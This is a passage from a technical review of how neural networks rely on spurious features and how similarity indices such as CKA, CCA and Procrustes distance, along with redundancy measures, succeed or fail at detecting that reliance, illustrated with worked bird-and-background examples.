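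Simpler networks are not always less robust. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that raising the learning rate made networks both easier to compress and less vulnerable to shortcuts. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. They increased it until training became unstable, on datasets that included coloured digits, pairs of digits, CelebA and Waterbirds.

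Higher learning rates generally improved accuracy on data without the correlation. On coloured digits, the accuracy gap between the best and worst learning rates was about 4 percentage points for a simple fully connected network, 23 for a ResNet-18 and 31 for a ResNet-50. Networks trained with higher learning rates also kept more of their accuracy when the researchers deleted 10% to 90% of the neurons.

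Compressibility and low rank are different properties. Suppose a layer has ten neurons, each active for only one of ten equally common classes. One neuron is enough to describe any single image, so the activations are highly compressible, but after centring the layer has an effective rank of 9. If all ten neurons instead carried the same signal, the effective rank would be 1, but no single neuron would account for most of an image's activation. So although the study counts against a general link between simplicity and shortcuts, it doesn't directly contradict the results on effective rank.

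Barsbey and colleagues propose that large learning rates work by increasing the loss on early mistakes. Networks usually learn the spurious feature first, so they get aligned images right and conflicting images wrong. Large learning rates quickly increase the size of the outputs, which makes both the right and the wrong predictions more confident.

For two classes, if the outputs differ by m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) for a correct answer and log(1 + e^m) for a wrong one. Suppose 2.5% of images are conflicting, meaning that the shortcut gets them wrong. They contribute about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and about 95% at m = 5, where they dominate training.

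Across training runs, accuracy on balanced data correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting images. This supports the explanation, but Barsbey and colleagues varied the learning rate, not the loss share. The experiment also doesn't show that compressibility improves robustness. Moderately large learning rates improved accuracy before they made the activations sparser, so the researchers consider sparsity a by-product.

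### Which feature comes first in the spectrum

A theoretical analysis of contrastive learning helps explain why low rank might remove a core feature before a spurious one. Contrastive learning is a form of self-supervised learning that matches altered versions, or views, of the same photograph. In *Views Can Be Deceiving*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that these alterations can blur the difference between classes. For example, cropping a photograph might remove a bird's beak but leave the land behind the bird.

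They model this as a graph in which the connection between two images is the probability that both arise as views of the same photograph. In the Waterbirds case, let the connection be p for images with the same bird type and background, q if they share only the background, r if they share only the bird type, and t if they share neither. All four groups are the same size. The graph then has four main directions, whose eigenvalues are, up to a common factor:

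| What the direction separates | Eigenvalue | Example: p = 10, q = 4, r = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same value for every image) | p + q + r + t | 17 |
| Water and land backgrounds | p + q − r − t | 11 |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | p + r − q − t | 7 |
| Matching and mismatched combinations | p + t − q − r | 5 |

The background ranks above the bird whenever q is larger than r. The training objective in the analysis scales each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so in the example the variances of the background and bird coordinates have a ratio of 11 to 7. A three-dimensional representation keeps both features, but a two-dimensional one keeps only the constant and the background. If r were larger than q, the two-dimensional representation would keep the bird instead of the background.

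This order comes from what the alterations preserve. The groups are equal in size, so a correlation between bird and background doesn't explain it.

Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the connections by training classifiers to tell pairs of groups apart and measuring their errors on altered images:

| Dataset | Groups sharing only the spurious feature | Groups sharing only the class | Groups sharing neither |
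|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |

The order matches the assumption on all four datasets. But the classifiers used CLIP's representation, so a high error could mean that CLIP encodes the birds poorly, not that the alterations hid them. Because the measurements are of existing images, they also don't show what changing the alterations would do.

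The theory helps explain why balancing the groups during self-supervised training has had mixed results. Hamidieh and colleagues resampled the training data to balance the groups, then fitted a head to balanced data. Repeating minority images until the groups were equal raised worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA, but lowered it by 0.3 points on Waterbirds and 19.4 points on a version of CIFAR-10 with coloured lines. If the alterations favour the spurious feature, balancing the groups can't be expected to reverse the order.

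They had more success with pruning. During training, they passed one view through the usual backbone and the other through a copy with the smallest weights in its later layers set to zero. The backbone had to give both views similar representations. Worst-group accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.1% on CelebA and from 48.3% to 56.3% on Waterbirds, though 56.3% is still close to guessing. These results show that restricting part of a network during training can improve a core feature, but the effect of this pruning on the spectrum is unclear.

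### Variation within each group

A spectrum computed over all groups together reflects both differences between groups and variation within them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) computed a separate covariance matrix for each group, using networks fine-tuned on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, with classes balanced where necessary.

Within each class, the largest eigenvalue of the minority group was at least as large as that of the majority group in every training run, except for one run on CelebA. In most cases, the class with the highest ratio of minority to majority eigenvalue also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups.

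Greater spread within a group can cause errors even when the group's average position is on the correct side of the decision boundary. In the two-coordinate example, head B (6c + s) outputs +1 for a waterbird on land and +11 for one on water. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the output, the head misclassifies 2.3% of waterbirds on land. Doubling the standard deviation raises this to 15.9%, while errors on waterbirds on water remain negligible.

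The strongest direction within a group affects accuracy only if the head gives it weight, which may be why the group with the largest eigenvalue did not always have the lowest accuracy. The evidence is also correlational. Small samples tend to exaggerate the largest eigenvalue, so some of the difference may reflect the size of the minority groups. Using equal numbers of images from each group would remove that bias from the comparison.

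### Core and spurious directions

The idea that low rank helps or harms depending on which directions it removes explains some of these results well. Spurious features are often easier to learn, and Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features take up more variance. Pressure toward low rank would therefore tend to remove the core feature first, as it did with the coloured digits. A correction restricted to the directions where errors concentrate can improve robustness because it leaves the representation intact and gives the core feature more influence.

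The large-learning-rate results might also fit, if those networks are compressible because they have discarded spurious features. Attribution maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction, showed less reliance on spurious features at high learning rates. But the maps don't establish which directions the representation dropped, and the proposed mechanism works through the loss on conflicting images, not through rank.

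Loss of directions can't explain every failure, since two heads on the same frozen backbone differed by 26 points on conflicting digits. It also doesn't explain why minority groups are more spread out.

A direct test would compare deleting directions that mainly encode the core feature with deleting the same number that mainly encode the spurious feature, using the same trained backbone and random deletions as a control. Researchers would refit the head on the same data after each deletion, so any difference in worst-group accuracy would come from which directions they deleted and not from how many.

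## Comparing two representations with similarity indices

Many claims about richness compare two networks, such as the claim that a debiased network "keeps the features" of the original, or that two training runs learn "different features". Similarity indices quantify these comparisons by scoring how similar the two networks' representations of the same n images are. They don't need labels for any feature.

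### What an index should ignore

Swapping two neurons does not change any predictions if the corresponding weights in the head are swapped too, so a similarity index should not depend on the order of neurons. A head can also compensate for rotating the whole representation or scaling it uniformly, and the common indices are unaffected by these changes as well.

Whether an index should ignore stretching along a single direction is more contentious. A linear head can undo any invertible linear transformation, so an index meant to compare what is linearly decodable should ignore stretching. But stretching changes a feature's strength, which affects what a new head learns from limited data. The indices below differ mainly in how they treat stretching.

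Let the matrices X and Y hold the two representations, with one row per image, one column per neuron and every column centred. For any matrix M, ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly across images. Their correlation is ρ₁. CCA then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. Stretching a direction leaves every ρ_i unchanged. The mean of these values is a simple summary. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) instead computes the weighted mean Σα_iρ_i / Σα_i. The weight α_i is Σ_j |h_i·x_j|, where h_i is the i-th weighted sum in X, scaled to length 1, and x_j is the column of X for neuron j.

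**Linear CKA** is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in X and each neuron in Y. The full formula gives the same value as the earlier version of CKA, which used dot products between images. *POUR* (2025) gives short proofs that rotation and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged. Rotation preserves every dot product between images, and the scaling factor cancels in the ratio.

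**Procrustes distance** starts by scaling both matrices so that ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. It then rotates X to match Y as closely as possible and adds up the squared differences that remain:

min over rotations R of ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where ‖·‖\* is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. (Reflections count as rotations here, and columns of zeros make up any difference in the number of neurons.) The result is 0 for a perfect match and 2 at most.

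### Deleting the bird

In the two-coordinate example, X has a bird coordinate c = ±1 and a background coordinate s = ±5. Let Y keep only the background. Over the four images, XᵀX has 4 and 100 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, YᵀY is 100, and XᵀY has the entries 0 and 100. Therefore

CKA = 100² / (√(4² + 100²) × 100) = 10,000 / 10,008 ≈ 0.999.

The core feature is missing from Y, so no head on Y can do better than guessing on balanced groups, but CKA is almost 1. The bird accounts for 4% of the variance, and CKA reduces its influence further by squaring the variances, so the bird contributes 4² = 16 to a sum in which the background contributes 100² = 10,000.

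CCA gives ρ₁ = 1, because both representations contain the background. Y has no second direction, so the mean correlation is 1 if we average over one direction and 0.5 if we average over two. The formula in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) divides by the number of neurons in the first representation, so the mean depends on which representation comes first. With X first, PWCCA weights the two directions by 10 and 2, which gives 10/12 ≈ 0.83.

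The next table compares X with three alternatives.

| Second representation | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Mean canonical correlation, over two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only: s | 0.999 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Bird only: c | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.5 |
| Both, with a stronger bird: 5c and s | 0.73 | 0.34 | 1 |

CKA scores a representation that has lost the bird as much more similar to the original than one that encodes both the bird and the background perfectly. Procrustes distance puts them in the same order, but with a smaller gap. CCA correctly separates the complete representation from the two incomplete ones, but it gives the same score whether the bird or the background is missing.

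CCA also gives noise as much weight as features. Suppose two networks had the same bird and background coordinates, and each also had eight noise coordinates of its own with variance 1. With many images, the mean canonical correlation would be 2/10 = 0.2, while CKA would be 626/634 ≈ 0.99.

Researchers sometimes count a representation as changed when a similarity index falls below a threshold. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) studies how instructions placed before a conversation alter a language model's activations, and uses an average CKA of 0.95 as its threshold. In a representation made of two independent features, one per coordinate, the weaker feature could account for almost 25% of the variance and be removed without CKA falling below 0.95.

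The same paper proves that if a small change E is added to the activations, 1 − CKA is at most about 2‖E‖²/‖XᵀX‖. Deleting the bird gives ‖E‖² = 4, so the bound is about 0.08, but CKA actually drops by only 0.0008. The paper treats this insensitivity to small changes as an advantage. It is useful when small changes are noise, but it also means that CKA can barely change when a weak core feature is deleted.

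### Equally useful features with unequal variance

The example would matter little if important features accounted for a large share of the variance in networks' representations. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute statistically independent features. Each feature determined its own output, so all were equally important to the task. In most experiments, the networks computed every feature with over 95% accuracy on held-out data.

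The features still took up very different shares of the variance, as in the earlier example of one easy and one hard binary feature. In that example, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one. The gap narrowed but did not close when the network was trained on the hard feature first. Features present in 10% of the training inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. In transformers that output several answers in sequence, the features they output earlier generally took up more variance.

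Part of the remaining gap arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on but not both, or it can check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". These methods produce different internal patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance explained by all patterns of the relevant inputs, and also trained the hard feature first, the gap vanished. Their later paper, *Representation biases* (2025), adds that the natural ways to represent a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation, which is not true of nonlinear features. So two networks can compute the same hard feature and still have dissimilar representations.

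A feature with low variance could still be important. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, Lampinen and colleagues moved the representation along the direction associated with one of them. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other, except when they moved the representation extremely far along the hard feature's direction. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller movement. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance left the network guessing about the hard feature.

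Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. In one experiment, two networks that both computed hard features (whether the sum of several inputs was odd) had a lower RSA similarity to each other than either had to a network that computed only easy features. Using cosine distance instead of ordinary distance gave similar results.

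The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. In images of single objects, ResNets represented shape with more variance than colour, although they learned colour faster. Convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers) favoured colour. A researcher therefore can't correct a similarity score by assuming it overweights easy features by a fixed amount. The evidence comes mostly from small networks and synthetic data, although *Representation biases* cites similar findings in larger models trained on more natural data.

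### Changing the score without changing the predictions

CKA can also be low when two networks behave identically. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Inadequacy of CKA as a Measure of Similarity* that one can sometimes manipulate CKA heavily without substantially changing what a network does. According to the summary of their work in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), one way is to shift the representations of a subset of the inputs.

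The two-coordinate example shows how this works. Add 20 to the bird coordinate of every waterbird, so that c is 21 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds. Head B (6c + s) gives the same four predictions as before. After centring, the bird coordinate is ±11, and

CKA = (44² + 100²) / (√(4² + 100²) × √(484² + 100²)) ≈ 0.24.

A larger shift of the waterbirds lowers the score toward 0.04. The mean canonical correlation stays at 1 because, after centring, the shift only stretches the bird coordinate.

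Noise can have a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong noise spread over many neurons. If the shared part has k dimensions and there are P inputs, CKA is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.014 for two dimensions and 10,000 inputs. Someone looking for networks that solve a task in different ways could therefore mistake added noise for a new solution.

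Small samples instead inflate CKA. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* notes that standard CKA approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows relative to the number of inputs, even for unrelated random matrices. If the neurons are independent and have equal variance, the expected score for n images and p neurons per network is roughly p/(p + n). Two unrelated representations with 2,048 neurons each would then score about 0.79 on the 532 balanced images that DFR uses on Waterbirds, and about 0.17 on 10,000 images. Real representations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which reduces the bias. A corrected version of CKA leaves out each image's comparison with itself, and its score can be negative.

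CCA cannot give meaningful results when a representation has more dimensions than there are data points. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019), which popularized CKA for neural networks, shows that the same is true of any index that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation. With 532 images and 2,048 neurons, some weighted sum of neurons can generally fit any centred pattern across the images, so all the canonical correlations can be 1 even for unrelated networks.

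### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation, rather than comparing how the two representations arrange the images. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, freeze both parts and train a simple, usually linear, layer between them. If the combined network is about as accurate as the one that supplied the later layers, the first network's representation contains the information those layers need.

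In the example, suppose we stitch the background-only representation to head B. The new layer must produce both of the head's inputs from s alone. On balanced groups, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, so stitching detects the loss that CKA misses. If the background matches the bird in 95% of the images used for training and testing, accuracy falls only to 95%. With head A (c + s), accuracy does not drop on either set of images, because that head's predictions already follow the background.

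The result therefore depends on the images and on the network that receives the representation. It also depends on which representation is converted into the other, because a linear layer can turn the two-coordinate representation into the background-only one but can't do the reverse.

The stitching layer is trained on the task, so it may learn things that the first network did not. Control tasks address the same problem for probes. At the last layer, stitching is nearly the same as probing, because a trainable linear layer followed by a fixed linear head is itself a linear classifier. Stitching is more informative at earlier layers, where the frozen layers that follow perform substantial computation.

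### Do the scores track behaviour?

Ding and colleagues tested CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes distance against what networks do. They began with two simple checks on BERT.

The first test was whether an index gives a small distance between the same layer of two networks that differ only in their random seed. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such networks than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. CKA did better, giving a smaller distance between the two seventh layers than between the seventh layer and layer 4 or 10 of the same network. Procrustes distance could distinguish layers once they were four or five layers apart.

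In the second check, Ding and colleagues deleted directions of variation from BERT's last layer, starting with the weakest. They recorded when the distance from the original representation exceeded the distance between representations from two models trained with different random seeds. They also trained linear probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy and the complete representation gave 80%.

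| Index | Directions deleted before the index detects a change | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

By the time CKA registered a difference larger than that between seeds, more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing had gone.

They then built larger benchmarks. In each, they chose the representation with the highest accuracy on some test as a reference and measured its distance from every other representation in the set. A good index should give larger distances to representations whose accuracy differs more from the reference's. The scores below are rank correlations between distance and accuracy difference, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

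| What varies | Accuracy measured | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: layer and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: deleted directions and pretraining seed | Probe for sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs where shared words mislead | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
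| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs about numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: training seed | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The last four rows concern data that differ from the training data. The third row is the most relevant to spurious correlations. It uses 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds on MNLI, the dataset of logical relations between sentences. The test contains pairs in which one sentence does not follow from the other, even though they share their words. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A network that treats shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other gets these pairs wrong. The copies did about equally well on ordinary MNLI, but their accuracy on this test ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

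All three indices tracked these differences to some extent, even though Ding and colleagues computed the representations on ordinary MNLI sentences. This is evidence that a representation can reveal something about reliance on a shortcut before the shortcut fails. CKA tracked the differences least well, and the gaps between indices were statistically significant for most layers.

However, it would be difficult to choose a robust network this way. The reference was the network that did best on the misleading pairs, so finding it required data on which the shortcut fails. Distances from an arbitrary network would not show which networks are more robust.

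None of the indices did well on the last three tests. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little between networks, or that differences due to pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together.

They explain CKA's insensitivity with a case in which two representations vary along the same directions but with different singular values. In this case, Procrustes distance is the sum of the squared differences between singular values, and all the CCA measures give a distance of zero. CKA depends on products of squared singular values, so the largest singular values dominate it.

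### Grouping networks by their shortcut

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks for images, text and graphs (data in which items are connected by links). One of its six tests checks whether a measure can distinguish networks that learned to rely on a shortcut to different degrees.

For images, Klabunde and colleagues assigned a colour to each class and placed a small coloured dot at a random position in every picture as a shortcut. They trained three groups of five networks, in which the dot's colour indicated the correct class in 0%, 75% or 100% of the training images. They discarded groups trained at 25% and 50% because their accuracy was not clearly separate from that of the others. The shortcut was an added token for text and extra input values for graphs. They then computed representations on a fixed test set in which the shortcuts were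 random and so no longer indicated the class.

An index passes if it gives higher similarity to pairs of networks from the same group than to pairs from different groups. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every same-group pair ranks above every different-group pair. Of the 105 pairs, 30 are same-group pairs, so random ranking would score about 0.29.

The table also includes Jaccard similarity, which measures how much an input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between the two representations. It is the number of neighbours shared by both representations divided by the number found in at least one, averaged over inputs.

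| Data and network | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-101 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| ImageNet-100, large vision transformer | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| MNLI, SmolLM2 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
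| Flickr image graph, GCN | 0.28 | 0.58 | – | 1.00 |
| Flickr image graph, GraphSAGE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SmolLM2 is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and GCN and GraphSAGE are networks for graph data.

On ImageNet-100, CKA and Procrustes distance separated the groups perfectly for six of the seven networks. CKA neglects weak features but still worked well here, perhaps because a fully reliable dot changes much of what a network learns. For BERT on film reviews, CKA was only slightly better than chance. For GCN on the Flickr graph, it was no better than chance, although Jaccard similarity separated the groups perfectly.

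Even a perfect score means only that networks with similar training have similar representations. Networks that follow the dot resemble each other, but so do networks that ignore it, so using the index to identify networks that use the shortcut requires a reference network whose behaviour is known.

Networks that differ only in their random seed are harder to tell apart. In another ReSi test, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten such networks for each architecture and correlated the CKA dissimilarity between pairs of networks with their difference in accuracy. On ImageNet-100, the correlations for the seven architectures ranged from −0.26 to 0.36. On CIFAR-100, they ranged from −0.20 to 0.90, with the large vision transformer highest. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs, so good performance in one field is a poor guide to performance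 in another.

### What a similarity score can support

A high CKA with a robust network is weak evidence that a representation encodes the core feature, because the score can be nearly 1 even when that feature is missing. For the same reason, a high CKA between part of a layer and the whole layer, which some papers use to measure redundancy, is weak evidence that the layer is redundant. Low CKA between two networks is also weak evidence that they have learned different features, since strengthening the bird feature, shifting one class or adding noise lowers the score without adding any feature.

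CCA is better suited to testing whether two representations contain the same linearly decodable information, but only when there are many more images than neurons and little noise. Whitening both representations before computing CKA has a similar effect. In the background-only comparison, whitening lowers the score from 0.999 to 0.71, but it also gives noise the same weight as the bird.

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) cites the finding by Kornblith and colleagues that linear CKA reliably matches corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, where several other indices fail. Ding and colleagues' results on layer depth support this. In large enough samples, a CKA close to 1 also shows that the two representations' strongest directions of variation match.

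Weighting features by strength can also be justified. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on a frozen representation, making the easy and hard features equally good predictors of the label. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. An index dominated by strong features may therefore indicate which features a new classifier will tend to use, even though it is a poor guide to which ones it could use.

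If labels for the spurious feature are available, researchers can remove its influence by comparing representations only on images with the same value of that feature. Among birds on water, the two-coordinate representation still varies with the type of bird, while the background-only one is constant. In real networks, other variation would remain, and the core feature could still be too weak to affect the score. Fitting a separate probe for bird type to each representation, on balanced groups, would test more directly whether the representation encodes it.

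## Copies within a layer and features missed by a single training run

Researchers also test whether a small share of a layer's neurons performs as well as the whole layer. If it does, the layer is redundant, and they sometimes count this redundancy as richness. The other neurons may or may not help when a correlation in the training data no longer holds, depending on what they encode.

Suppose one bird classifier has ten neurons that all encode the background, and another has three neurons, one each for the beak, the plumage and the background. Each neuron outputs +1 if its cue suggests a waterbird and −1 if it suggests a landbird. The beak and the plumage always match the label, while the background matches it in 95% of the training images.

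The ten background neurons are an extreme case of redundancy through copying. Nine of them could fail without any loss of accuracy. But all ten output −1 for a waterbird on land, and no head using only these neurons can do better than guessing on balanced groups.

The three-neuron network has predictive redundancy. For a waterbird on land, the beak and plumage neurons are each +1 and the background neuron is −1, so a head that adds them gets +1, which is correct. The prediction stays correct as long as the head gives the background less weight than the beak and plumage combined.

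### Shared and unique information

Partial information decomposition is a formal way to separate what two sources share from what each one adds. It builds on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, split the information that sources R₁ and R₂ give about a target Y into four parts:

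I(Y; R₁, R₂) = redundant + unique to R₁ + unique to R₂ + synergistic.

Either source alone provides the redundant part, and only the two together provide the synergistic part. Since I(Y; R₁) is the redundant part plus the part unique to R₁, and likewise for R₂, a definition of the redundant part fixes the other three. Williams and Beer define it as

Σ_y p(y) × min_i I(Y = y; R_i), where I(Y = y; R) = Σ_r p(r|y) log₂(p(y|r)/p(y)).

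For each label, this takes the smaller of the two amounts of information and then averages over labels.

If the two types of bird are equally common, the label carries 1 bit, and the beak provides all of it. The background provides 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.5) ≈ 0.714 bits about each label. The next table applies the formula to several pairs. The "second cue" is another spurious feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the background's errors.

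| Pair | Redundant | Unique to the first | Unique to the second | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak, background | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, its copy | 0.714 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background, second cue | 0.714 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Beak, plumage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beak, its copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The decomposition gives beak and plumage the same values as two copies of the beak, because it depends only on the distribution of the data, and in these data the two features always vary together. Distinguishing predictive redundancy from copying requires images in which one feature changes without the other, whatever calculation is used.

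Researchers also disagree about how to define the redundant part. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that Williams and Beer's formula does not fully capture redundancy. One problem is that it compares amounts of information, not content. If the target is the result of two independent coin tosses and each source reveals a different one, the formula counts 1 bit as shared.

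*Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that avoids this. The information unique to the background B, given the core feature F, is the smallest value of I(Y; B | F) over all joint distributions that keep the relationship of Y to B and of Y to F unchanged. This definition gives no shared information for the two coins and agrees with the older formula for the pairs in the table.

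Halder and colleagues propose this quantity as a measure of how spurious a dataset is. On Waterbirds, they estimate that the background has far more unique information than the bird has information of any kind. That seems to contradict the first row of the table, where the background has no unique information because the beak already determines the label. The discrepancy probably arises because they first compress the foreground and background images into clusters with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input. Clusters that help rebuild an image don't necessarily separate the types of bird, so the estimate probably reflects how much easier backgrounds are to summarize. It may still be useful, since worst-group accuracy rose as the estimate fell when they mixed the backgrounds to varying degrees.

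### Random subsets of neurons

Wide networks contain copies of features. Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, silenced the others and measured test error without retraining. Beyond a critical subset size, the gap between this error and that of a large ensemble shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons kept, the same rate at which averaging repeated measurements of one quantity reduces error. Keeping four times as many neurons therefore halved the gap.

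The critical subset size was about 100 of 512 neurons for CIFAR-10 and about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100. Subsets of this size classified almost every training image correctly. Linear regression could also rebuild the whole layer from such a subset almost perfectly, and the remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons. Doimo and colleagues call these subsets clones.

*Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (2025) cites results of this kind as evidence that redundancy contributes to robustness. Redundancy plausibly helps against noise, since averaging ten copies with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a tenth. But averaging can't correct for a misleading background.

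Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, tested whether random subsets are enough for new tasks. They picked neurons at random from the last layer before the head, trained a new linear classifier on those neurons alone, and repeated this for five subsets of each size. Their measure is

DR = 1 − f/N,

where N is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest subset size whose average accuracy, divided by the accuracy of the full layer, is at least δ. Accuracy here is a probe's test accuracy on the new task.

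A random 20% of the neurons in a layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The next table shows the share of neurons one can drop while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy (δ = 0.9). Flowers has 102 classes and Pets has 37.

| Network | Neurons | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
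| ResNet-18 | 512 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| ViT-S/16 (vision transformer) | 384 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The same ResNet-50 layer looks highly redundant for CIFAR-10 but not for Flowers, so redundancy depends on the task as well as the layer. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons.

A network with a high redundancy score can still need more neurons than one with a lower score. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 scores higher than the vision transformer but needs about 205 neurons, compared with about 115 for the transformer. Width raises the score, and the redundancy almost disappeared in a version of ResNet-50 with only eight neurons in the last layer.

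The bigger problem for robustness is that the formula compares a subset only with its own full layer, so here it ranks a useless representation well above a useful one. The ten background neurons score 0.90 because any one of them does as well as all ten. They get the same score on balanced groups, where both the subset and the full layer perform at chance. The beak, plumage and background neurons score only 0.33 on balanced groups, because a single random neuron averages 83% there and it takes two to reach the 90% threshold.

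### Why random neurons are enough

To explain why random subsets work, Nanda and colleagues compared them with principal components, the directions along which a representation varies most. A probe on k random neurons was less accurate than a probe on the k directions with the most variance when k was below about 20% of the layer, and about as accurate above that. Random neurons also did much better than the k directions with the least variance. They conclude that a large enough random subset of k neurons captures roughly as much variance as any k directions could, although similar accuracy on four object-recognition tasks is only indirect evidence of that.

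They also tried random projections, in which each of the k inputs to the probe is a random weighted sum of all the neurons. These did clearly worse than random neurons, so it matters how the layer is reduced to k numbers.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered slightly to cause errors, increased redundancy. In an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a random 10% of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k also increased redundancy. Dropout, which silences random neurons during training, had almost no effect at any strength, although one would expect it to encourage copies. CKA between part of a layer and the whole was about the same across image datasets, while probe accuracy differed greatly, so a high CKA did not guarantee good performance.

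Adversarial training makes networks robust to small changes in pixels, but the study did not test whether the more redundant networks also cope better when a spurious correlation breaks. It found that the accuracy lost by dropping neurons came mostly from a few classes. A subset of neurons that keeps 90% of average accuracy could therefore do much worse on the smallest group.

### Simple features get more copies

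In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) counted how many neurons in a network copied each feature. They trained a small network to tell handwritten 1s on reddish backgrounds from 5s on greenish ones. Of the 32 neurons in the last layer before the output, 26 had a correlation above 90% with colour and 4 had one above 90% with shape. The network's accuracy was 99.9% on images with the usual colours and 59.1% when the colours were random.

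Copying gives a feature more influence on the head. If a layer holds d copies of one feature and one copy of another, equally predictive feature, the maximum-margin classifier (the one with the smallest weights that keeps every training example a fixed distance from the boundary) gives all d + 1 neurons the same weight. The copied feature then has d times the total influence of the other.

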